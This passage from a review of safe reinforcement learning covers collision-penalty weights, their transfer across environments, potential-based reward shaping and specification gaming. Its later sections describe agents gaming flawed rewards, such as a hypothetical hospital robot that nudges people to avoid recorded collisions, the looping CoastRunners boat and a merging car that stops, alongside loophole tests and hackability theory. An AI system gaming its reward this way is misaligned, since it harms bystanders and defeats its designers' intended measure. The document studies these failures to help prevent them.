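Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a weight at a different stage. Their agent trains once, and afterwards it adapts to new tasks by drawing on a record of its recent episodes while its parameters stay fixed. The weight affects only the choice of actions after training:

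new probability of an action ∝ original probability × exp(−w × predicted cost)

Suppose two actions would be equally likely if costs were ignored, and their predicted costs are 0 and 1. At w = 0.3 the agent picks the higher-cost action 43% of the time, and at w = 10 about once in 22,000 choices. Kwon and colleagues divided costs by their standard deviation in each environment's training data, so differences in units explain little here either.

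Researchers tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Among the weights that did not clearly reduce the return, they looked for the one with the fewest episodes over the cost limit. This weight was 0.3 in both DarkRoom, a grid with hidden obstacles, and HalfCheetah with a hidden speed limit. It was 1 for a small robot driving to a goal among hazards and 10 for Ant. No tested weight met the rule in CarGoal, where a car-like robot has the same kind of task as the small robot, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest. In both driving environments, a larger weight sometimes led to more episodes over the limit.

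Kwon and colleagues then applied each weight to tasks that the agent had not seen in training. In the grid and the two driving environments, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the new tasks. HalfCheetah and Ant had new speed limits.

| Environment | Weight | Episodes over the limit, no weight | Episodes over the limit, with weight | Change in return |
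|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | −5% |
| PointGoal | 1 | 13.9% | 13.7% | −4% |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | −4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Ant | 10 | 21.0% | 17.4% | −5% |

The weights still helped a little in three environments and made almost no difference in the other two. None caused the reckless or motionless behaviour that a transferred weight can produce. But the new tasks resembled the old ones, the agent did not retrain, and most of the weights were small. Kwon and colleagues did not search for the best weight on the new tasks, so it is unclear how much better a retuned weight would have done.

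### When a heavy penalty stops learning

The calculations in the earlier sections compare finished policies. An agent in training starts out moving almost at random and improves only in small steps, so it may never reach the policy that would score best.

Knox and colleagues accept that a penalty that suits a skilled robot can stop a beginner from moving. Whether it does depends partly on the building. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per trip and the penalty weight w is 100, so it breaks even if it collides on 10% of trips. In a wide hall, a beginner might collide on only 5% of trips, so it would gain 5 points per trip and keep practising. In narrow corridors, it might collide on half of its trips and lose 40 points per trip, so it would learn to move less and get too little practice to improve. A weight of 100 would therefore train a good robot in the hall but a motionless one in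 the corridors. This failure to transfer can occur even when the best policy, an expert's record and the return-cost frontier are the same in both buildings.

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) reports this kind of failure with a simulated two-jointed arm. The arm had to reach a target without touching a ball-shaped obstacle, and the target and obstacle had new random positions in each episode. The arm lost points for its distance from the target and gained 2 for each step spent within 3 cm of it. A collision ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 200 steps. The researchers trained the arm for 15,000 episodes at each of four collision penalties.

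| Collision penalty | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 20 | It headed straight for the target and never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | It earned about as much reward as at 200, with twice as many collisions |
| 200 | It had half as many collisions as at 100 |
| 1,000 | It had fewer collisions, but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets |

At the lowest penalty, ten steps near the target made up for a collision. When a target was out of reach, the arm could also avoid further distance penalties by hitting the obstacle, which started a new episode. Pham and colleagues describe staying near the start as optimal at a penalty of 1,000, but this is doubtful because the arm could sense both the target and the obstacle, so a skilled policy could have reached many targets without a collision. Their other explanation, that the penalty discouraged exploration, is more plausible.

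The range of weights that keep a robot safe without stopping it from learning the task can be much narrower. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred a very high safety cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. In two simpler tasks, they started with a weight of 1,000 that the algorithm could later lower. The robot stayed within the safety limit, but its return could still suffer substantially.

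A weight can also become too small as an agent gets more skilled. In another run with the four-legged robot, an adjustable weight kept the cost roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run, which made leaving the safe region far more rewarding, and the cost rose sharply before the algorithm could raise the weight enough.

Large penalties also make the learning signal noisier. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, warn that very large penalties can destabilise neural networks because they increase the variance of the reward. If 1% of trips end in a collision, a weight of 1,000 subtracts an average of 10 points per trip. But because most trips lose nothing and a few lose 1,000, the standard deviation is about 99 points. For a robot that earns 10 points per trip, that noise can easily hide a small improvement in its driving.

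Learning can be slow even in a small problem without a neural network. Kalweit and colleagues built a maze-like set of paths in which the most rewarding routes passed through unsafe states. One agent received an unlimited penalty for entering an unsafe state, and another could not consider unsafe moves. Both could learn the same best route, but the second needed 25% less experience with one tempting side branch and up to 90% less with ten. The agent with the penalty had to discover each danger separately, so it took longer to learn the larger problem even though its penalty was unlimited.

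### The same weight with different algorithms

The previous section showed that a higher weight cannot increase the cost if training finds the best policy and the penalty measures cost the same way the designer does. Several of Tessler and colleagues' results break this pattern. Humanoid used slightly more torque at a weight of 100 than with no penalty (30.5% against 28.6%), while its return fell from 617 to 119. Swimmer's torque rose from 30.4% with no penalty to 37.4% with the smallest one. Training penalised discounted torque while the limit applied to average torque, which could explain some of this. But discounting hardly explains why Humanoid's return nearly doubled at a weight of 0.1, since the best policy without a penalty should earn at least as much as any other. More likely, training without the penalty had not found a good policy.

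The choice of algorithm can change what a weight does. Spoor and colleagues ran their main sweep with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from fresh experience. They repeated the circle task with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, at 15 weights with five runs each. Soft actor-critic produced a different frontier, and PPO achieved more return for a given cost. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a team may have to retune the weight when it switches algorithms, even if the robot, task and reward stay the same.

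Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested weights from 0.00001 to 100 on five of the robots that Tessler and colleagues had used, again with a penalty on torque. They found no single weight that worked well for all five. Weights up to 0.1 usually gave high returns but broke the limit, while weights of 1 and above usually reduced both the violations and the return. At a weight of 0.1, Swimmer scored about 200, compared with 16.5 in Tessler and colleagues' experiment. This comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in more than the algorithm.

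Hu and colleagues' sweep can show only so much about ordinary reinforcement learning because their learner combined a standard agent with an evolving population of other networks. These networks supplied much of the agent's experience and were selected without regard to the penalty. Under heavy weights, HalfCheetah's violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing share of experience from networks that pursued reward alone, which a stronger penalty on the agent could not fully offset.

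### What direct tests of transfer would need

Most experiments with penalty weights stay within one environment or search for a new weight in each. They show that the best weight differs between environments and that small changes to it can matter a great deal. Few studies tune a weight in one environment and then use it to train agents in another. The six-robot comparison comes closest because it includes results for Ant's weight on five other robots, but it penalized torque rather than collisions and was not designed to tune a weight on Ant.

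Even the better comparisons change many things at once. Moving from Ant to HalfCheetah changes the body, the reward scale, the difficulty of learning and the link between torque and speed. The four navigation tasks of Spoor and colleagues share a robot, but they differ in their goals, their rewards and the hazards that count as a cost. If a weight fails in such a comparison, any of the causes described so far could be responsible. A warehouse company usually needs to know only whether the weight still works when the building changes but the robot and the task stay the same.

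To test transfer directly, researchers could tune a weight in one building and then use it to train new agents in buildings that differ in a single property, such as the width of the aisles or the number of people. The slippery grid in *ROSARL* varied a single property, but its algorithm learned a new penalty each time. Researchers would keep the reward, the algorithm and the rules for ending an episode the same, and count collisions per trip. They would also search for the best weight in each new building to measure how much worse the reused one performs. They would have to repeat the training in the original building too, because many of the weights that Spoor and colleagues selected missed their cost limits by a wide margin even in the tasks used to select them.

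## Reward shaping and its limits as a safety tool

A collision penalty gives an agent no feedback until it hits something. A robot that passes a shelf with a centimetre to spare gets the same reward as one that passes a metre away. Designers therefore often add hints, such as a small penalty for coming close to an obstacle or a bonus for each metre of progress, which is called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found that 13 shaped the reward. Some hints only affect how fast an agent learns, while others change which policy is best, and a theorem from 1999 makes it possible to distinguish the two kinds.

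### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

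The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a numerical example of how reward shaping can fail. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 point per round, so without discounting, an agent that never stops will eventually earn more than one that reaches the goal.

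Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal with and without shaping, whatever function Φ the designer chooses. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step back loses those 3 points. A step forward followed by a step back loses 2 points in total, as it did without shaping.

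The reason is that the potentials cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

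Suppose a delivery robot drives past a shelf. The designer sets the potential to 0 on open floor, −2 near the shelf and −5 right beside it. The table shows the robot's path with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the shelf | 0 | −2 | −1.8 | −1.80 |
| Drives up beside it | −2 | −5 | −2.5 | −2.25 |
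| Starts to move away | −5 | −2 | +3.2 | +2.59 |
| Reaches open floor | −2 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.46 |

The last column adds up to zero, the same total a robot would get by staying on open floor throughout. The robot loses points as it approaches the shelf and gets them back as it leaves.

The proof Klassen presents applies the same argument to each state separately. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the state's potential, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not change during training.

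Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. A shaping reward of another form may do no harm in the building where the designer tested it but change the best policy in the next one. Rewards written by language models can have the same weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not potential-based and so lack this guarantee.

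### When an episode ends

The shaping terms cancel only if the potential is zero in the state where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, at γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

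This condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, as in the highway simulator discussed earlier. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c at every step is the same as using a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For a bonus of 1 point at γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. To satisfy the condition, the last step would have to add 100 points instead of 1, which would make up for the bonuses the agent stops receiving when the episode ends.

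Müller and Kudenko also apply the condition to training runs that stop at a time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the usual potential at the time limit, because discounting at γ = 0.99 has shrunk it to about 4% of its size after 324 steps.

### Why the guarantee does not provide safety

A potential multiplied by 10 or 1,000 is still a potential. A designer can therefore reuse a potential-based hint in any building, at any weight, without making the best policy either safer or less safe.

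In the earlier environment B, the shortcut gains 6 points over the detour but ends in a collision on 2% of trips. A collision penalty of 120 reduces its average advantage to 3.6 points per trip. Adding a potential of −1,000 along the whole shortcut would not change that difference.

A designer might try to turn the collision penalty into a potential by setting Φ to −100 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and to 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the robot would lose 100 points on contact and get them back as it pulled away. If a collision ended the episode, the final potential would have to be zero, so the robot would receive no penalty.

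An agent never gets back the reward it loses to an ordinary collision penalty. The penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy does not apply, and the penalty's effect depends on how environments differ. Müller and Kudenko note that an incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward because shaping cannot create it. An incentive to avoid crashing likewise has to come from a collision penalty or a cost limit.

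The theorem also does not cover behavior during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping in a 9 × 9 grid containing a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent could see only nearby squares. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start.

The potential must be zero when an episode ends, so an agent with a negative potential gets a shaping reward for stepping into the lava, equal to the amount needed to bring its potential up to zero. When the potential is based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal receives about 0.5 points for stepping into the lava but only 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Shaping adds the same total over a whole episode whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, and only the goal also brings the task reward. However, an agent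 that has rarely reached the goal has had little chance to learn that doing so yields more reward overall.

The straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training and did not measurably speed up learning, while a potential based on the shortest walkable path did. The rule for final states applies to both potentials, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Straight-line distance can also draw the agent up to the lava instead of towards the gap. In 20 further runs, the bonus rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat, as with the bicycle, and no agent learned the task.

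### Penalties for proximity and risk

Most proximity penalties are not potential-based, because the agent loses points at every step it spends near an obstacle and does not get them back when it leaves. If the delivery robot lost 2, 5 and 2 points at the three positions near the shelf, driving past would lose it about 8 points at γ = 0.9, while crossing open floor would lose it none. Such a penalty can make a robot choose the safer route, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

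Adding a proximity penalty also brings back the problem of choosing a weight. At a collision penalty of 120, the robot in environment B takes the detour only if the shortcut adds more than 3.6 points per trip in proximity penalties. In environment C, where the shortcut gains the robot less and is less dangerous, the threshold is 1.4 points.

The effect of a penalty for driving close to walls also depends on how wide the corridors are. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide loses 0.2 points for every step on which it is within 50 cm of a wall. In a corridor 2 metres wide, it can drive down the middle without a penalty. In one that is 1.4 metres wide, it has at most 40 cm on each side, so it loses points on every step however well it drives. A trip of 60 steps loses 12 points, more than the 10 points it earns for a parcel, so the robot does best by staying parked, even if it would never have touched the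 walls.

Designers choose different shapes for these penalties. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) sets the penalty by dividing a fixed coefficient by the distance between a robot arm and the obstacle, so halving a short distance roughly doubles the penalty. According to the paper, this encourages collision-free behaviour but does not formally guarantee it.

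Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, built a more elaborate version for self-driving cars, which they call a risk field. An elliptical zone surrounds each nearby vehicle or obstacle. The penalty is highest at the point of contact and fades to almost nothing at a desired clearance. One part of the penalty uses a fixed clearance, while another uses the distance that the car might need to stop. For a stationary obstacle, that distance is about 9.7 metres at a speed of 6 m/s and 4.1 metres at 3 m/s. (For vehicles on crossing paths, the second part uses the time left before a collision.)

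Calculating clearance from speed and braking removes some of the guesswork in moving to a new car or road, but someone still has to choose how heavily to weigh the risk penalty against the reward for progress.

The researchers trained cars in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights, then tested them at three intersections not used in training. The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk penalty. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

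| Traffic density | Collisions, no risk penalty | Collisions, with it | Left the road, no risk penalty | Left the road, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The risk penalty lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, but cars left the road more often, which offset almost half of that gain. They did so even though leaving the road carried a 50-point penalty, at least as large as the penalty for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues regard the increase as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the route.

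The cars were not retrained for each traffic density, so the table shows how well their policies transferred, not how well the reward weights did. The experiment also did not test a larger collision penalty in place of the risk penalty, which might have prevented some of the same crashes.

### A potential field around the obstacles

Hao made that comparison with the robot arm that had to reach a target behind two pillars. In the main version of the task, the arm observed only its own position and velocity and the target's location. The pillars drifted by up to 1.5 cm but otherwise stood in the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn roughly where they were, but it could not observe their width. Hao trained the arm with pillars of 3 cm radius, then tested it with radii of up to 5.5 cm.

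Besides the collision penalty of 0.2 points per step, the arm lost points whenever it came within 8 cm of a pillar. At a distance of d centimetres from the surface, the penalty per step was

1.5 × ((8 − d)/8)²

This comes to about 0.38 points at 4 cm and 1.5 points at the surface, so coming close could lose the arm more points than the collision penalty. The term is called an *artificial potential field*, after a classical planning method in which obstacles repel the robot. The program subtracts the field's value at every step, rather than the change in that value, so the term does not have the potential-based form despite its name. Hao says this explicitly and intends the term to change the best policy.

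Hao also trained arms without the field but with collision penalties 25 and 50 times as large. The table gives the average smallest gap between arm and pillar at the training size and the share of episodes in which the arm reached the target without colliding.

| Reward | Gap at 3 cm radius | Safe success at 3 cm | At 4 cm | At 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
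| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 and the field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

At the training size, all four rewards worked about equally well. With wider pillars, only the field kept the arm safe. A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, and the arm also loses points for every step, so the highest-scoring path passes close to the surface. The penalty of 10 widened the gap between the arm and the pillar somewhat, perhaps because the pillars' drift makes a very close pass risky. But only 2 of the 10 arms trained with it succeeded safely in at least half of the episodes at the largest size, compared with all 30 arms trained with the field. A penalty above 10 might do better, but Hao did not test one.

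The arms with the field followed the same paths at every pillar size, so when the pillar radius grew by 25 mm, the average gap shrank by 25 mm, to 22.9 mm. They had learned from the field to leave enough room for the wider pillars. Hao also trained arms that could observe the pillars. Those without the field still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest size, and those with it in at most 1.2%. The extra room made paths about 19% longer, and the arms with the field failed to reach some of the farthest targets.

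These results are from one simulated task with a fixed layout, in which the arms could pass through the pillars.

Like the driving experiment, this one tested whether a policy transfers. Hao did not train new arms with the same field weight in a different layout. A smaller test in the original layout, with ten arms per setting, suggests that the weight would need to be chosen carefully in a new layout too.

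| Weight of the field | Gap at 3 cm radius | Collisions at 5.5 cm | Safe success at 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 5.8% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 67.8 mm | 1.4% | 54.4% |

Halving the weight left too little room for the widest pillars. Doubling it almost eliminated collisions, but three of the ten arms never learned to reach the target. Changing the weight by a factor of two in either direction spoiled the result, whereas the best collision weights in Spoor and colleagues' navigation tasks differed by a factor of six.

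### Separating hints from the true reward

Knox and colleagues recommend that designers write down the true reward, which measures the outcomes they care about, separately from any shaping, and report the return under both. Of the ten driving papers they examined in detail, eight used reward shaping. None of the eight made this separation or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, and only two acknowledged the shaping. One of these, on the racing game, reported that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

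Other papers used rewards for steering straight, overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles. These behaviours are often signs of good driving, but none is good in every situation. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Trading one real cost, such as fuel, against another can be worthwhile, but Knox and colleagues warn that an agent may give up safety just to collect more of a shaping reward.

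Whether a proximity penalty represents a real harm or only a training hint depends on who is nearby. A robot that passes 10 cm from a hospital patient may frighten them without touching them, and that harm belongs in the true reward. In an empty warehouse, passing close to a shelf matters only because it might lead to a collision, and a correct collision penalty already accounts for that risk. If 120 points is the correct collision penalty, adding a proximity penalty of 4 points per trip would make the robot in environment B give up a worthwhile shortcut. The designer could instead use a potential-based hint or phase out the proximity penalty before training ends.

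## Specification gaming under collision penalties

When the warehouse robot drove fast at w = 10 and had five collisions per shift, it made the trade-off its designer had specified. In *specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, the agent scores well through behaviour that the reward fails to describe, without producing the result the designer intended. Knox and colleagues consider both names unfair to the agent because it has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

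A designer can correct a badly chosen penalty weight by adjusting it, but fixing specification gaming usually requires changing what the reward measures. A heavier penalty can make the gaming worse.

### Contacts that the sensor misses

The collision signal c is only a proxy for harm. It stays at 0 in a near miss, and also when the robot stops suddenly in a corridor and a nurse steers a trolley into the wall to avoid it, because the robot has touched nothing. Faulty or limited sensors make c a worse proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a robot that had to grasp an object but instead fooled the program scoring its attempts by placing itself between the object and the camera.

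Suppose the delivery robot records a collision whenever its motion sensor detects a jolt. In the warehouse it hits only steel shelves, and every contact jolts it, so the count is correct. In the hospital it can also creep up to people and push them gently until they step aside, which causes no jolt and so isn't counted. The table adds this nudging policy to the earlier hospital example, again with invented figures.

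| Policy | Parcels per shift | Recorded collisions | Actual contacts | Return at w = 5 | Return at w = 50 | Return at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 10 | 10 | 250 | −200 | −700 |
| Careful | 15 | 2 | 2 | 140 | 50 | −50 |
| Nudging | 20 | 0 | 12 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot can nudge, no penalty weight produces careful driving, because careful driving returns at most 150 points and nudging always returns 200. If the robot could not nudge, any weight between 18.75 and 75 would produce careful driving. The robot instead drives fast below a weight of 10 and nudges above it, so raising the weight from 5 to 50 increases actual contacts from 10 to 12 per shift. The earlier proof that a higher weight cannot add collisions does not apply here, because the penalty leaves out contacts that the hospital cares about.

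A limit on recorded collisions would not help either, because nudges are not recorded and so satisfy even a limit of zero. Singha (2026) notes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still game its reward. The hospital needs a better sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, before it can usefully tune the penalty weight or the collision limit.

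No amount of testing in the warehouse would have revealed this loophole. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, and suggest that trial-and-error tuning had removed them. But tuning can remove only the loopholes that agents find in the test environment.

Some cases could be classed as either specification gaming or a badly chosen penalty weight. For example, a car can learn to crash because crashing ends the episode. A large enough collision penalty prevents this, even though the fault lies in the rule for ending episodes.

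### The boat race and a test for loopholes

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of gaming. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but receive no direct reward for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

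DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as the progress reward did for the bicycle. A designer who noticed only the crashes might add a collision penalty. This would give the boat a reason to circle without crashing, or to collect targets elsewhere if it could not avoid crashing in the lagoon. The boat would still earn nothing for finishing the race.

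OpenAI considered learning a reward from many similar games, but warned that if leaving the road has only a small penalty in many racing games, an agent might wrongly treat it as minor where the stakes are higher. The learning algorithm would then be making the same mistake as a designer who reuses a penalty weight in a new environment.

Knox and colleagues propose a test for loopholes. The designer takes a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, makes the smallest change that removes the behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. At w = 50, a shift of nudging has a return of 200 points and a shift of careful driving has a return of 50, so the hospital's reward fails the test.

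At w = 5, fast driving also scores higher than careful driving, but only because the weight is too low. The designer can distinguish this failure from the nudging failure by checking whether another weight would reverse the ranking. Careful driving scores higher than fast driving at any weight above 18.75, but no penalty weight makes it score higher than nudging.

The test works only after someone has noticed the behaviour, and some loopholes reduce performance only slightly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a check that does not require training an agent. A person ranks several possible outcomes, and the designer compares that ranking with the reward function's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.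 It ranges from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise returns 4 on average, so it ranks above parking. If a person prefers parking to that risk but agrees with the rest of the ranking, five of the six pairs match and the score is 0.67. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to the score selected rewards that trained good policies 41% more often. The study used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid. The check would reveal the hospital's loophole only if someone thought to include nudging among the outcomes.

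### Which flawed rewards caused harm

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and measured how they performed under the true reward. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, social-distancing policy in a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

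| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Mis-set weight? | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Yes | No | No |
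| Pandemic | Political cost left out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Yes | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | No | Yes | No |

Four of the nine proxies were mis-set weights, and only one of those, the penalty for lane changes, lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five proxies. This is weak evidence that bad weights are safer than other flaws, because the researchers chose how far off each weight was. The two categories also overlap, since leaving out the political cost has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Similarly, a designer who forgets collisions has in effect chosen w = 0.

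Two further results from Pan and colleagues suggest that the other three weights may not be harmless. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards moved together early in training, but longer training eventually reduced the true reward. This supports Knox and colleagues' concern that a final agent with more training can find risks that the test agents missed. One of the researchers also labelled individual traffic and pandemic policies as acceptable or problematic. Of the 22 policies trained with mis-set weights, 16 were labelled problematic, compared with 22 of 52 for the other flaws. However, the labels are relative and leave out ambiguous policies.

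#### The car that stopped merging

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded the average speed of all vehicles instead of a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars, and all of them drive at 20 m/s if one car merges. If that car stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 22 m/s, which raises the average to 20.9 m/s even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

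The stopped car behaves like a robot whose collision penalty is too high, but it stops because it gets more reward when its absence lets the other cars go faster. Lowering a collision penalty might therefore not make it move. A designer who has seen heavy penalties immobilise robots could easily blame the collision penalty by mistake.

#### Sudden drops and early warnings

In four of the nine cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once it passed some level of capability, which made the true reward drop sharply. The drop was hard to predict from tests on weaker agents or from the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Pan and colleagues measured that correlation over 30 runs for each agent they checked, and it was clearly positive in most cases where the true reward fell. A designer who finds that recorded collisions usually track real harm therefore cannot assume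 that they still will after more training.

Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely had a similar effect to using larger networks. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. But greater capability helped in Riverraid with the added shooting penalty, where larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, and a different simulator might not have had that bug.

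Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but none of their detectors was reliable across all the tasks. Guessing would score 50%. The detector that used the average difference in actions scored 81% and 89% on the two sets of policies trained with mis-set reward weights, but only 53% where speed had replaced commute time in the reward and 45% where political cost was missing from it. A detector that used the range of the differences scored 88% where political cost was missing, but only 57% where the proxy measured speed near the merge.

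### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can rule out gaming altogether. They call two rewards *hackable*, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ raises one and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy return can never decrease the true return, whatever path training takes.

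"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that when policies can act at random, some change of policy will almost always raise the return under a proxy reward while lowering it under the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds for nearly optimal policies alone, or for nearly deterministic ones alone.

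The result uses the same fact as the zero-duality-gap proof, that a policy's return is a weighted sum of its action frequencies. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a region of that space, so some policy always produces such a change.

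Skalse and colleagues proved the opposite for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The warehouse illustrates both results. Suppose a collision does 100 points of harm but the designer sets w = 50.

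| Policy | Return at w = 50 | True return at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 250 | 0 |
| Careful | 350 | 300 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Careful on 10% of shifts, otherwise parked | 35 | 30 |

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable on the first three policies, because they don't rank any two of those policies in opposite orders. Adding the random policy makes the rewards hackable, since it has a lower proxy return than fast driving but a higher true return. Careful driving is still best under both rewards, so a well-trained robot would behave correctly despite the wrong weight.

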